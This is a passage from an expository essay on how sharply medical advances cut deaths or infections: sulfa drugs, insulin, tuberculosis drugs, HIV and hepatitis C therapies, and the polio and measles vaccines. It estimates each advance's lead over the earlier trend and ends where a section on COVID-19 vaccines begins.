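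Better evidence comes from trials on erysipelas, a skin infection caused by the same bacteria. Doctors in Glasgow assigned patients in rotation to a sulfa drug or to ultraviolet light. The infection stopped spreading sooner in patients given the drug. Both groups fell ill at the same time and place, so weaker bacteria can't explain the difference. Deaths were too rare for the trials to show whether the drug saved lives.

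The estimate for scarlet fever is the least secure of the three, even though streptococci cause this disease too. Jayachandran and colleagues attribute a larger percentage fall in deaths to sulfa drugs for scarlet fever than for any other disease they studied, yet at least two controlled trials in the 1930s found no benefit. The disease had been growing milder since the late nineteenth century, and small trials of a mild disease can easily miss an effect on deaths. If 1 per cent of patients die, a trial with 100 in each group would average only one death per group. The drugs may have prevented fatal complications without shortening the fever. But part of the estimated fall could also have occurred because the disease began growing milder faster than before.

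### Better obstetrics, transfusion and penicillin

The comparison with tuberculosis doesn't rule out better obstetric care as an explanation, because better care would lower deaths in childbirth but not deaths from tuberculosis. Gordon attributes the fall in maternal mortality after 1936 partly to medical committees that investigated maternal deaths and partly to better control of bleeding.

The timing of the fall points to sulfa drugs more than to other changes in maternity care. *Maternal, fetal and neonatal mortality* dates the spread of prenatal care and hospital delivery to the 1920s and 1930s, and that of blood transfusion and drugs that make the womb contract to the 1940s. Prenatal care and hospital delivery had therefore been spreading for years before the sudden fall, and the other two mostly came after it. Transfusion also treats bleeding and would have done little for women with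 an infection. In London too, maternal mortality fell very slowly until sulfa drugs arrived, according to a health report for 1949 in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*.

Cleaner deliveries could have prevented infections, and Colebrook had been improving hygiene at Queen Charlotte's since 1930. But hygiene mainly lowers the number of women who fall ill, while Colebrook's trial measured deaths among women who were already infected. Dividing the national fall in deaths between prevention and treatment would require reliable counts of infections as well as deaths.

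Over a longer period, obstetric care must have mattered. Campop (2025), a blog by population historians at Cambridge, reports that maternal deaths, stillbirths and deaths in the first week of life in Britain all changed little between 1800 and 1940 and then fell sharply. A drug for infections after birth can't prevent stillbirths, so much of the improvement after 1940 must have had other causes. But childbed fever deaths in England and Wales had already fallen by 72 per cent between 1934 and 1940.

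Penicillin came too late to explain most of the fall in deaths from childbed fever. By 1944, when it started to become available, the death rate in England and Wales was already about 85 per cent below its 1934 level. Penicillin did help against staphylococci, which caused 4 or 5 per cent of childbed fever deaths and which sulfa drugs treated less well. In 1949 London recorded no deaths from infection after childbirth for the first time, although 14 women died of infections after abortions.

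### Who benefited

Jayachandran and colleagues found that sulfa drugs benefited white Americans more than Black Americans. Unequal access to doctors is an obvious explanation. If the bacteria had just become weaker, the two groups would probably have gained more equally. *Heterogeneity in disease resistance and the impact of antibiotics in the US* also raises the possibility that populations differ in their natural resistance to bacteria, so the same drug can save more lives in one than in another.

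*Maternal Mortality and Women's Political Voice* (Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) found that the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937 reduced maternal deaths more in regions where women had a stronger political voice. This is more evidence against weaker bacteria as the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the drugs from that of better obstetrics, because those regions may also have improved obstetric care.

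Some effects lasted into adulthood. *The long run economic effects medical innovation and the role of opportunities* (2026) examines how the drugs' arrival affected the later education and earnings of people who were young children at the time. Black Americans gained more in less discriminatory states, while white Americans showed no similar pattern.

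## Drugs that made fatal diseases treatable

Childbed fever ran its course within days or weeks, so doctors soon knew whether a sulfa drug had saved a patient. Type 1 diabetes, tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C can take months to decades to kill. Drugs can now cure most patients with tuberculosis or hepatitis C, and lifelong treatment can control type 1 diabetes and HIV.

### Insulin

Insulin is a hormone that lets the body's cells take up sugar from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, which often starts in childhood, the pancreas stops making it. The body then burns fat instead of sugar, and the resulting acids build up until the patient falls into a coma and dies. Before insulin treatment, people who developed diabetes before age 30 lived another 1.4 years on average, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Relative Risk of Mortality*.

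From 1915 the American physicians Frederick Allen and Elliott Joslin treated diabetics with long fasts and permanent undernourishment. Mazur (2011), in *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?*, examined Allen's case records from the Rockefeller Hospital in New York. Of 22 patients under age 20, 16 had died by February 1918. Allen acknowledged that four of his 76 patients had starved to death. Mazur accepts that fasting probably prevented some comas but found little sign that it otherwise prolonged life, though the records contain no comparison group. Allen's most famous patient, Elizabeth Hughes, weighed 75 pounds when she fell ill at 11 and 45 pounds in the winter of 1921–22. She then received insulin and lived to 73.

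Frederick Banting and Charles Best had extracted insulin at the University of Toronto in 1921. A 14-year-old boy received it in January 1922, and companies were producing it within a year, according to *A Historical and Epistemological Review of Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*. With a disease this deadly, doctors didn't need a controlled trial to see that it worked. The best figures come from Joslin's clinic in Boston. Secrest, Washington and Orchard, in *Mortality in Type 1 Diabetes*, give its death rates for diabetic children under ten:

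| Period | Deaths per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 824 |
| 1914–1922 | 386 |
| 1922–1926 | 61 |
| 1926–1929 | 19 |
| 1929–1938 | 8.1 |
| 1939–1947 | 3.3 |
| 1950–1961 | 1 |

A patient-year is one patient followed for one year. At a steady rate of 386 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, about 32 per cent of the children would die within a year, compared with about 6 per cent at a rate of 61.

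If we date each value to the middle of its period, the logarithm of the death rate was falling by 0.061 a year before insulin. The first insulin years were then well ahead of trend:

ln(386/61) / 0.061 − 6 ≈ 24 years

If the prior trend is extended as a straight line, the death rate was only three years ahead of it. That measure is useless here, because even a death rate of zero would have been only five years ahead.

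Insulin's 24-year lead depends on two early average death rates from one clinic, and the fall between them may not be entirely real. If doctors began to diagnose children earlier, each child would have spent longer as a patient before dying, and the death rate would have dropped even if nobody lived longer. If only half of the earlier yearly decline was real, the lead becomes about 55 years. Joslin's claims of progress before insulin are not much help, because Mazur shows that he once compared 408 deaths from before the new diets with a group of 500 made up of the same 408 and 92 later ones.

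Insulin also broke the earlier trend. The death rate among diabetic patients at the Joslin Clinic had been falling by about 6 per cent a year. From the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s it fell by about 12 per cent a year, as doctors learned to use the drug and antibiotics became available. The clinic was exceptional, however. At other clinics, 30 to 50 per cent of patients diagnosed in the 1920s died during a follow-up of at least 20 years.

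Children with diabetes who survived faced complications that few patients had previously lived long enough to develop. Secrest and colleagues report that heart and kidney disease caused 25 per cent of deaths among the Joslin Clinic's patients in 1914–22 and 77 per cent in the 1960s. Joslin had predicted in 1923 that diabetic children would live as long as anyone else. But the clinic's patients from 1923 to 1945 who had developed diabetes before 30 died at 44 on average, about 25 years early, according to *Physical and psychological long-term consequences of diabetes mellitus*. Among patients in Pittsburgh, life expectancy later rose from 53 years for those diagnosed between 1950 and 1964 to 69 for those diagnosed between 1965 and 1980.

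Time reported that the US death rate from diabetes was 68 per cent higher in 1940 than in 1922, even though insulin was saving children with the disease. Most people who died of diabetes were older and had what doctors now call type 2, in which the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly. More people were living long enough to develop it, and life insurance examinations were finding cases that doctors would once have missed. Insulin saved too few children to offset these trends.

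### Tuberculosis drugs

Tuberculosis of the lungs sometimes heals by itself, which makes a drug's effect harder to judge. In the 1940s British doctors prescribed months of bed rest and sometimes collapsed a diseased lung to rest it. The disease still killed about half the people who developed it, according to *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004).

Streptomycin, which Albert Schatz and Selman Waksman obtained from soil microbes, interferes with the way bacteria make proteins. Britain could afford only a small supply from the United States, too little to treat everyone, so the Medical Research Council used part of it for a randomised trial that began in 1947. The patients were 15 to 30 years old and had severe, recent tuberculosis in both lungs. All were prescribed bed rest, and sealed envelopes prepared from a list of random numbers determined who would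 also receive streptomycin. Three specialists graded the X-rays without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

Crofton, who coordinated the trial at one of the hospitals, gives these deaths:

| Period | Streptomycin and bed rest (55 patients) | Bed rest alone (52 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 4 (7%) | 15 (29%) |
| Next six months | 8 | 9 |
| Whole year | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |

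The Clinical Times gives the six-month death rate for bed rest as 27 per cent, which would be 14 deaths. With either figure, streptomycin reduced deaths by about three-quarters in the first six months but by only half over the year. Among patients who survived the first six months, 16 per cent of the streptomycin group and 24 per cent of the bed-rest group died in the next six.

Streptomycin's benefit to tuberculosis patients faded because the bacteria became resistant. Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, cite a study in which the share of bacteria that could withstand the drug rose from about one in 89,000 at the start of treatment to one in 367 after five weeks. A severe case involves between 100 million and 10 billion bacteria. If one in 100,000 is resistant, even the lower figure includes about 1,000 resistant bacteria before treatment. Streptomycin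 kills the others, and the resistant ones multiply.

A second drug helps because few bacteria resist both. If resistance to each drug is equally rare and arises independently, one bacterium in ten billion resists two drugs, and one in a million billion resists three. The largest infection would contain about one bacterium that could survive two drugs, and almost certainly none that could survive three.

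Trials confirmed this reasoning. The MRC's next trial added para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a synthetic drug developed in Sweden. After 120 days, resistance to streptomycin had appeared in 70 per cent of patients on streptomycin alone and in at most 9 per cent of those who also took PAS. A third drug, isoniazid, arrived in 1952 and, when used alone, led to resistance about as often as streptomycin did.

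The US Public Health Service tested the combinations on thousands of patients, as Ferebee and Mount (1957), in *Chemotherapy of Tuberculosis, Progress and Promise*, describe. In its first trial, with 541 patients, streptomycin cut deaths within a year from 20 to 10 per cent. Later trials counted patients who still had live bacteria in their sputum after 40 weeks:

| Treatment | 1952 trial | 1953 trial |
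|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid alone | 38% | – |
| Streptomycin and PAS | 39% | – |
| Isoniazid and streptomycin | 25% | 17% |
| Isoniazid and PAS | – | 8% |
| All three drugs | – | 6% |

Patients on isoniazid and streptomycin did better in the second trial than in the first, so part of the improvement down the table may come from differences between the trials.

When patients took all three drugs for one to two years, as few as 4 per cent relapsed. Crofton's team in Edinburgh reported curing all its patients with tuberculosis of the lungs, which other doctors refused to believe for several years. The team had found that treatment failed because doctors prescribed unsuitable drugs or patients stopped taking them, and had organised its clinics to prevent both. Today, according to Kerantzas and Jacobs, four drugs taken over six months typically cure 85 per cent of new cases, and up to 98 per cent.

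Over about 15 years, doctors went from losing half their patients to curing nearly all of them. This improvement can't be expressed as years ahead of the prior trend, because there was no earlier series of drug results to extrapolate. The change was more abrupt for tuberculous meningitis. The disease had killed almost everyone who developed it, so the MRC tested streptomycin without a control group. *Tuberculous Meningitis* (McKendrick, 1952) reported that 35 of 77 patients admitted to a hospital near Bristol since 1948 were still alive.

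British doctors adopted streptomycin much faster for tuberculous meningitis than for tuberculosis of the lungs. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015) explains that the government released the drug for meningitis in August 1947, while the trial in lung patients was still running. Doctors could not freely prescribe it for other patients until November 1949. Even then, many held back because the trial had reported no cures and they feared spreading resistant bacteria.

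US deaths from tuberculosis fell from 40 per 100,000 people in 1945 to about 10 in 1955. They had already been falling by almost 4 per cent a year between 1930 and 1945, before there were any effective drugs. Compared with that trend, the 1955 figure was well ahead:

ln(40/10) / 0.04 − 10 ≈ 25 years

This lead built up over a decade. Deaths fell by an average of 13 per cent a year, which put them about two and a half years further ahead of the old trend each year, so this was a trend break rather than a discontinuity. Drugs may not have started the faster decline. Time reported that tuberculosis deaths among US insurance policyholders were 11 per cent lower in the first five months of 1947 than a year earlier, and the Public Health Service was only starting its first trial in those months. Ferebee and Mount still thought that better treatment must account for most of the fall over the decade,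 with fewer new cases and earlier diagnosis contributing less.

### Combination therapy for HIV

HIV destroys immune cells until the patient develops AIDS, the stage at which other infections and cancers become deadly. *Causes of Death in HIV Patients* cites a study of people diagnosed with AIDS before 1986, in which 51 per cent died within a year and 85 per cent within five years.

HIV makes many errors when it copies its genes, so, like tuberculosis bacteria, it quickly becomes resistant to a single drug. From 1996 doctors combined three drugs, usually two that block the enzyme that copies the virus's genes into DNA and one that blocks the enzyme that cuts its proteins to size. A virus would need several mutations at once to escape all three. The drugs can't remove virus that lies dormant in long-lived cells, so the infection returns if the patient stops treatment.

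Frank Palella and colleagues (1998) followed 1,255 HIV patients with very weak immune systems at nine US clinics. Their death rate fell from 29.4 per 100 patient-years in early 1995 to 8.8 in the second quarter of 1997. Patients on the most intensive drug combinations did best, though the researchers didn't assign treatments at random.

Before-and-after comparisons like this can mislead if the patients change. *Survival of AIDS patients in Sao Paulo-Brazil* reports that, among 6,594 patients, the share who injected drugs fell from 28 per cent before combination therapy to 13 per cent afterwards, while the share with more than eight years of schooling rose from 46 to 61 per cent. Later patients might therefore have survived longer even on the old drugs. However, their immune cell counts at diagnosis were about the same as those of earlier patients, so they were not diagnosed at an earlier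 stage.

This explanation is less plausible for the national figures. US death certificates listed HIV as the cause of about 43,000 deaths in 1995 and 16,500 in 1997, a fall of 62 per cent. New infections had peaked in the 1980s, so deaths would probably have levelled off or begun to decline anyway, but they are unlikely to have fallen this fast.

The years-ahead formula gives a meaningless answer here, since it divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was negative because deaths were rising before 1996. *Causes of Death among People Living with AIDS* found a similar pattern in the city of São Paulo, where the death rate rose until 1994, stayed level in 1995 and fell from 1996. The random-walk test used above for childbed fever is more useful. If US deaths would otherwise have had no trend, with random yearly shocks of 20 per cent, the fall by 1997 was about 3.4 standard deviations.

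Most of the US improvement came quickly. By a broader count, which includes people with HIV who died of other causes, about 50,000 people died in 1995 and 18,000 still died in 2008. But patients kept benefiting from better drugs and care. In an Italian group, deaths from AIDS fell from 1.45 per 100 patient-years in 1997–98 to 0.10 in 2020–22, according to *All-cause and Cause-specific Mortality in People With HIV in Italy in 1997–2022*. Deaths from all causes fell by a smaller proportion, from 2.67 to 0.71.

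Worldwide, AIDS deaths kept rising for eight years after combination therapy arrived. The United Nations programme on AIDS estimates that they peaked at 2.1 million in 2004 and had fallen to 630,000 by 2024. That is a decline of about 6 per cent a year, compared with 38 per cent a year in the United States between 1995 and 1997. The main obstacle was access to treatment, which cost more than $10,000 a year in 2000 and became affordable in poorer countries only after Indian manufacturers began to sell generic versions for a few hundred dollars. By 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were receiving treatment. Effective treatment also stops people from passing on the virus through sex, but an estimated 1.3 million people still caught it that year, partly because many carriers were untreated or didn't know they had it.

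### Curing hepatitis C

The hepatitis C virus slowly scars the liver, often without symptoms for decades, and can cause liver failure or cancer. Researchers count a patient as cured if blood tests find no virus 12 or 24 weeks after treatment ends, according to *Inhibitors of the Hepatitis C Virus Polymerase; Mode of Action and Resistance*. This standard test makes successive hepatitis C treatments much easier to compare than syphilis treatments were.

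The first treatment for hepatitis C was interferon, a protein that stimulates the body's defences against viruses. *Chronic Hepatitis C in the Direct-Acting Antivirals Era* describes flu-like symptoms, low blood counts and psychiatric problems as common side effects. Interferon cured few patients, but adding the antiviral drug ribavirin roughly doubled the cure rate. Pegylated interferon, which is attached to a polymer that keeps it in the blood longer, raised the rate again.

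Direct-acting antivirals block proteins that the hepatitis C virus needs to reproduce. *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine—2020* lists three targets: a protease, which cuts the virus's proteins to size, a polymerase, which copies its genes, and a protein called NS5A. In 2011 doctors began adding protease inhibitors to interferon and ribavirin. From 2014 they could combine direct-acting drugs and leave out interferon. One of the main trials, ION-1, gave 865 people with the most common type of the virus a daily pill containing two such drugs, with or without ribavirin, for 12 or 24 weeks. Each version cured 97 to 99 per cent of the people who received it. ION-1 had no interferon group, so measuring the improvement over interferon requires a comparison with older trials.

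The table's cure rates up to 2011 come from *Epidemiology and Elimination of HCV-Related Liver Disease*, with the midpoint used for any range. The 95 per cent rate for the 2014 treatments is an assumption. The last two columns show the lead in years over the trend since 1991, measured by the cure rate in percentage points and by the logarithm of the failure rate.

| Treatment | Year | Cured | Not cured | Lead by cure rate | Lead by failure rate |
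|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon | 1991 | 18% | 82% | – | – |
| With ribavirin | 1998 | 38% | 62% | – | – |
| Pegylated interferon and ribavirin | 2001 | 55% | 45% | 3 | 5 |
| With a protease inhibitor | 2011 | 75% | 25% | −5 | 0 |
| Direct-acting drugs only | 2014 | 95% | 5% | 4 | 24 |

The calculations for 2014 are

Cure rate: (95 − 75) / 2.85 − 3 ≈ 4 years

Failure rate: ln(25/5) / 0.059 − 3 ≈ 24 years

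Cure rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so even a perfect drug would have been less than six years ahead of the earlier trend in percentage points. The fivefold drop in failures is the better measure for 2014, because most patients in trials were already being cured by then and the remaining question was which patients would not be. By that measure the new drugs were a discontinuity, although their lead would be 12 years if they cured only 90 per cent of patients.

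The series also mixes different patients. The figure for 2011 covers only genotype 1, the most common type of the virus and one of the hardest to treat with interferon. Chen and Yu (2010), in *Evolution of Interferon-Based Therapy for Chronic Hepatitis C*, report that interferon with ribavirin cured about 30 per cent of patients with genotype 1 and 65 per cent of those with genotypes 2 and 3. For genotype 1 alone, the 2014 drugs were about 17 years ahead of the trend in failure rates, or just under nine years ahead if they cured 90 per cent of patients. Chen and Yu also give a cure rate of 8 or 9 per cent for interferon alone. Starting the series at 9 per cent instead of 18 would reduce the 24-year lead to about 22 years.

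These cure rates describe people who receive treatment, and most people with hepatitis C had not. The World Health Organization estimates that by the end of 2022 only 36 per cent of those infected worldwide had a diagnosis and 20 per cent had received direct-acting drugs. The share of infected people who are cured is roughly

share treated × cure rate = 0.20 × 0.95 = 19 per cent

If the same people had taken pegylated interferon and ribavirin, about 11 per cent would have been cured, rather than 19 per cent. By this point, better access could cure far more people than a better drug could. A drug that never failed would raise the share cured only to 20 per cent, but treating everyone with a diagnosis would raise it to 34 per cent.

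The drugs were expensive at first. A 12-week course of sofosbuvir, one of the main ones, had a US list price of $84,000. Generic versions later became much cheaper in many countries, but infected people without symptoms have little reason to ask for a test. About a million people a year still catch hepatitis C, including some who were cured before, because a cure gives no lasting protection. Deaths fall later than infections, since a patient with a badly scarred liver can still develop cancer after the virus is gone.

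### Comparing the four

This table compares the main improvement in each disease. The diabetes and HIV figures are death rates converted into the risk of dying within a year. A failure means a death in the first three rows and an uncured infection in the last.

| Disease | Comparison | Failures before | Failures after | Percentage points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, under ten | 1914–22 and 1922–26 | 32% | 6% | 26 | 5.4-fold |
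| Tuberculosis of the lungs | bed rest and streptomycin | 46% | 22% | 24 | 2.1-fold |
| Advanced HIV | early 1995 and mid-1997 | 25% | 8% | 17 | 3-fold |
| Hepatitis C | 2011 and 2014 | 25% | 5% | 20 | 5-fold |

Insulin made the largest difference on both scales, and it came when doctors had almost nothing else to offer. Streptomycin for meningitis was similar. But the lack of an earlier drug didn't guarantee a large jump, since streptomycin alone only halved deaths from severe tuberculosis of the lungs.

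Jumps are hardest to measure in years of earlier progress when no effective treatment came before them. The earlier trend for diabetes rests on two averages, one covering 17 years. There is no earlier trend for tuberculosis patients, and the one for AIDS was worsening. Hepatitis C has the best record because researchers kept testing new treatments against the same standard, and its cure rates had climbed for two decades before the drugs of 2014. Measured by failure rate, those drugs and insulin were both 24 years ahead of the earlier trend, but a diabetic child without insulin would usually have died within a few years, while most people with hepatitis C could expect to live for decades without treatment.

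This difference also affects how soon a drug can lower a country's death rate. US AIDS deaths fell within two years partly because many patients were close to death, already attended clinics and could get the drugs. A hepatitis C cure may prevent a death that would have happened twenty years later, but only if someone finds the infection first.

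## Vaccines, disease incidence and the speed of vaccine development

A hepatitis C drug helps only people who have been diagnosed. A vaccine needs no diagnosis, so a health service can give it to a whole age group within months. It can also protect people who never receive it, because people who can't catch a disease don't usually pass it on. New infections can therefore fall much faster after a vaccine is introduced than deaths do after a new drug.

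### How vaccination stops a disease from spreading

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of people one case would infect on average if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R0 × (1 − p) others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when

p > 1 − 1/R0

The herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune to stop a disease from spreading, is 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of people one case infects when no one is immune. Epidemiologists usually put R0 for measles at 12 to 18. At 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or 93 per cent. Two doses of measles vaccine are 97 per cent effective, so about 96 per cent of people would need both.

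Cases can fall quickly even before vaccination alone brings a population to the herd immunity threshold. In a country where measles circulates steadily, most people are immune from past infection, and each case infects about one other person. If a campaign immunises half of the people still susceptible, each case infects half a person on average, and cases halve about every two weeks. After five months they have fallen a thousandfold. Real declines are slower because campaigns take time, susceptible babies keep being born, and unvaccinated families often live near each other.

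### The 1954 polio trial

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, so a trial of a vaccine against paralysis had to be very large. *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* reports on a trial that covered 1.83 million American schoolchildren and used two designs. In the "observed" areas, doctors offered Jonas Salk's killed-virus vaccine to children in the second grade and used the first and third grades for comparison. In the "placebo" areas, half of the volunteers in all three grades received the vaccine and half received an inactive injection. Only the evaluation centre held the code that identified which injection each child had received.

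| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas, vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas, placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas, no injection | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Observed areas, vaccine | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Observed areas, first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

The vaccine's estimated effectiveness against paralysis was 72 per cent in the placebo areas and 62 per cent in the observed areas. The lower figure was probably an underestimate, because the comparison group in the observed areas, the first and third grades, included many children whose parents would not have volunteered them. Such children had less polio than those who received the placebo. They more often came from poorer homes, where children tended to be infected as babies and become immune early.

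*Fool's-gold science* gives the more familiar figure of 80 to 90 per cent. It describes a randomised trial of nearly two million children, but only about 420,000 were in the randomised groups and received an injection. The higher figure is close to the result for laboratory-confirmed polio cases. Other viruses can also cause weakness, and a polio vaccine could not have prevented those cases.

### US polio cases after 1955

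The figures for all cases up to 1957 and for paralytic cases in 1956 and 1957 come from Thrupp, Forester and colleagues' *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1957*. The totals for 1958 to 1961 are provisional counts to early December from CDC (1961). The figures for later paralytic cases come from Morris, Witte and colleagues' *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States, 1962-65*. The 1952 estimate comes from *Epidemics to eradication*.

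| Year | All reported cases | Paralytic cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 57,879 | over 21,000 |
| 1953 | 35,592 | – |
| 1954 | 38,476 | – |
| 1955 | 28,985 | – |
| 1956 | 15,140 | 7,911 |
| 1957 | 5,485 | 2,499 |
| 1958 | 5,775 | 3,301 |
| 1959 | 8,243 | 5,472 |
| 1960 | 3,121 | 2,218 |
| 1961 | 1,263 | 829 |
| 1962 | – | 691 |
| 1965 | – | 61 |

Health departments changed their definition of paralytic polio in 1955, the year the vaccine came into use. Before then, a doctor needed to find paralysis in two examinations at least 24 hours apart. Vaxopedia's *Have you heard this one?* (2018) explains that the new definition required paralysis 10 to 20 days after the illness began and again after 50 to 70 days, the schedule the field trial had used. Patients who recovered within a few weeks no longer counted as paralytic cases. The biostatistician Bernard Greenberg called much of the fall in paralytic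 polio from 1955 to 1957 "a statistical illusion", the Chicago Tribune reported. He added that doctors previously had a reason to report paralytic polio, because funds were available for those patients' bills.

The change in definition that Greenberg objected to affects comparisons across 1955, but it can't explain most of the decline. If the old definition had counted twice as many cases as the new one, the 1952 figure would shrink to about 10,500, and the fall to 829 cases in 1961 would be 92 per cent instead of 96. Total cases, paralytic and non-paralytic, also fell by 86 per cent between 1954 and 1957, and reclassifying patients from one group to the other doesn't change that total. If anything, the 1957 total was too high, because doctors reported many cases of meningitis from other viruses as non-paralytic polio.

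The best evidence that the vaccine worked is the ages of the patients. School clinics vaccinated most first- and second-graders in the spring of 1955, and paralytic polio was unusually rare that year at ages 7 and 8. As the vaccinated children grew older, the dip moved to ages 8 and 9 in 1956 and to 9 and 10 in 1957. A new definition of paralytic polio would instead have affected children of every age.

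### Was polio's decline ahead of trend?

As with AIDS, polio rates had been rising, so the lead in years is undefined. Reported cases rose from 8.5 per 100,000 people in 1935 to 23.9 in 1954, with a low of 1.3 in 1938 and a high of 36.9 in 1952. The rate was 3.2 in 1957.

Whether the drop in polio after the vaccine exceeds normal year-to-year variation depends on how one models the epidemics. Under the random-walk model, the 1957 rate is only about one and a half standard deviations below the forecast, because yearly changes before the vaccine were so large. But that model assumes that each shock lasts, and polio epidemics passed, so it is more realistic to treat each year's rate as scatter around a trend. A steady percentage rise fitted to 1935–54 predicts 43 cases per 100,000 in 1957, and the actual rate was more than four standard deviations below that. Even if the trend had stopped rising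 in 1954, the 1957 rate would be nearly four standard deviations below it. The 1955 rate was only about one standard deviation below the fitted trend, so on national totals alone, the low rate in the vaccine's first year could have been normal variation.

The decline was also uneven. Paralytic cases rose by two-thirds in 1959, mostly among unvaccinated young children. Thrupp and colleagues had recognized this risk in late 1957, when vaccine shipments slowed even though barely a third of people under 40 had received all three doses. Total cases did not fall below the 1938 low until 1961. Oral vaccines came into wide use from 1962, and by 1965 the rate was below 0.1 per 100,000. The break from the earlier trend in polio was therefore large and lasting.

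### Measles cases and measles deaths

The United States licensed its first measles vaccines in 1963. US public health records show how differently cases and deaths had behaved before then:

| Year | Reported cases | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 469,924 | 7,575 | 16 |
| 1962 | 481,530 | 408 | 0.8 |
| 1968 | 22,231 | 24 | 1.1 |

In 1962, as in 1920, nearly every child caught measles at some point, but far fewer died of it. Likely reasons include better nutrition and, later, antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows measles. In the six years after 1963, cases fell by 95 per cent, while the risk of death for each reported case hardly changed.

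On cases, the vaccine brought a dramatic break in a series that had shown no progress for four decades. On deaths, 95 per cent of the fall since 1920 had already happened. The lead in deaths by 1968 depends on the scale:

Straight line: (408 − 24) / 171 − 6 ≈ −4 years

Logarithm: ln(408/24) / 0.070 − 6 ≈ 35 years

The straight-line trend gives a small number of prevented deaths because few deaths were left to prevent. On a logarithmic scale, deaths fell along with cases. People who cite the earlier decline in deaths as evidence that the vaccine was unnecessary overlook this second fall, as well as the non-fatal harm, such as brain damage, that the vaccine prevented by preventing infections.

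### Measles and polio in 2026

*Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports 6,039 confirmed measles cases and nine deaths in the United States by 24 November 2026, compared with 2,289 cases in all of 2025. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles-elimination status that the country had held since 2000. Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day. The Americas as a whole had 58,213 confirmed cases and 82 deaths by mid-November, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

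A small drop in measles vaccination can have a large effect because coverage was already close to the herd immunity threshold. The share of American kindergartners with the vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. If R0 is 12 and the vaccine is 97 per cent effective, each case infects 0.92 others on average at the earlier coverage and 1.24 at the later coverage. Some communities have much lower coverage than the national average, and outbreaks usually start there.

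A country loses elimination status when one strain circulates for 12 months, however many people fall ill. US cases in 2026 are still only about 1 per cent of the number reported in 1962.

Wild polio survives only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had only six cases by early October, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026), after 31 in 2025. The two countries' combined total of 48 is close to the 2025 world total of 52 given in Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026). When the eradication campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. Counts of wild polio exclude outbreaks that start when the weakened virus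 in the oral vaccine regains its ability to paralyse.

### Vaccines with slower effects

Some vaccines have never caused a sharp fall in incidence. Doctors first used BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, in 1921. It protects young children from severe forms of the disease, but it doesn't reliably protect adults, who cause most infections. Most of the world's babies receive BCG, yet more than ten million people a year still develop tuberculosis.

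The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, took 34 years from the start of development in 1987 to a World Health Organization recommendation in 2021. Four doses prevented about 36 per cent of malaria episodes over four years among the older group of children in the main trial. Because only young children receive it, older children and adults go on infecting mosquitoes. The vaccine is still worth giving, because in a pilot programme in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths from all causes other than injury were 13 per cent lower among children of eligible age.

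### How fast can a vaccine be ready?

Development time is a natural metric for vaccines in an epidemic, when each month of delay means more deaths. Its weakness is the lack of an agreed starting point.

| Vaccine | Start of the clock | First in use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever | virus isolated, 1927 | 1937 | 10 |
| Polio | virus identified, 1908 | 1955 | 47 |
| Measles | virus isolated, 1954 | 1963 | 9 |
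| Mumps | sample taken, 1963 | 1967 | 4 |
| Ebola | virus identified, 1976 | 2019 | 43 |
| COVID-19 | genome published, January 2020 | December 2020 | 0.9 |

Mumps held the record before 2020. In 1963 Maurice Hilleman, a vaccine developer at the drug company Merck, took a throat sample from his sick daughter, and Merck had a licensed vaccine about four years later. But scientists had identified the mumps virus in 1934. Counting from then, mumps took 33 years, and measles holds the earlier record. With yellow fever as the first value, the lead of the COVID-19 vaccine on a logarithmic scale is

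Mumps from 1963: ln(4/0.89) / 0.0305 − 53 ≈ −4 years

Mumps from 1934: ln(9/0.89) / 0.00405 − 57 ≈ 510 years

Estimates of how far the COVID-19 vaccine was ahead of the earlier trend differ by five centuries depending on the starting date chosen for one earlier vaccine. In the first calculation, the COVID-19 vaccine only makes up for 53 years without a new record. In the second, the record had hardly improved since 1937, which inflates the lead. Neither figure is very useful. Before COVID-19, the first vaccine against a disease had always taken at least about four years to develop, while the COVID-19 vaccine took under eleven months.

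Even that depends on excluding updates to existing vaccines. In 2009 manufacturers won approval for a vaccine against a new pandemic influenza strain about five months after scientists identified the strain, because they could put it into a product they already made every year.

### What was new in 2020

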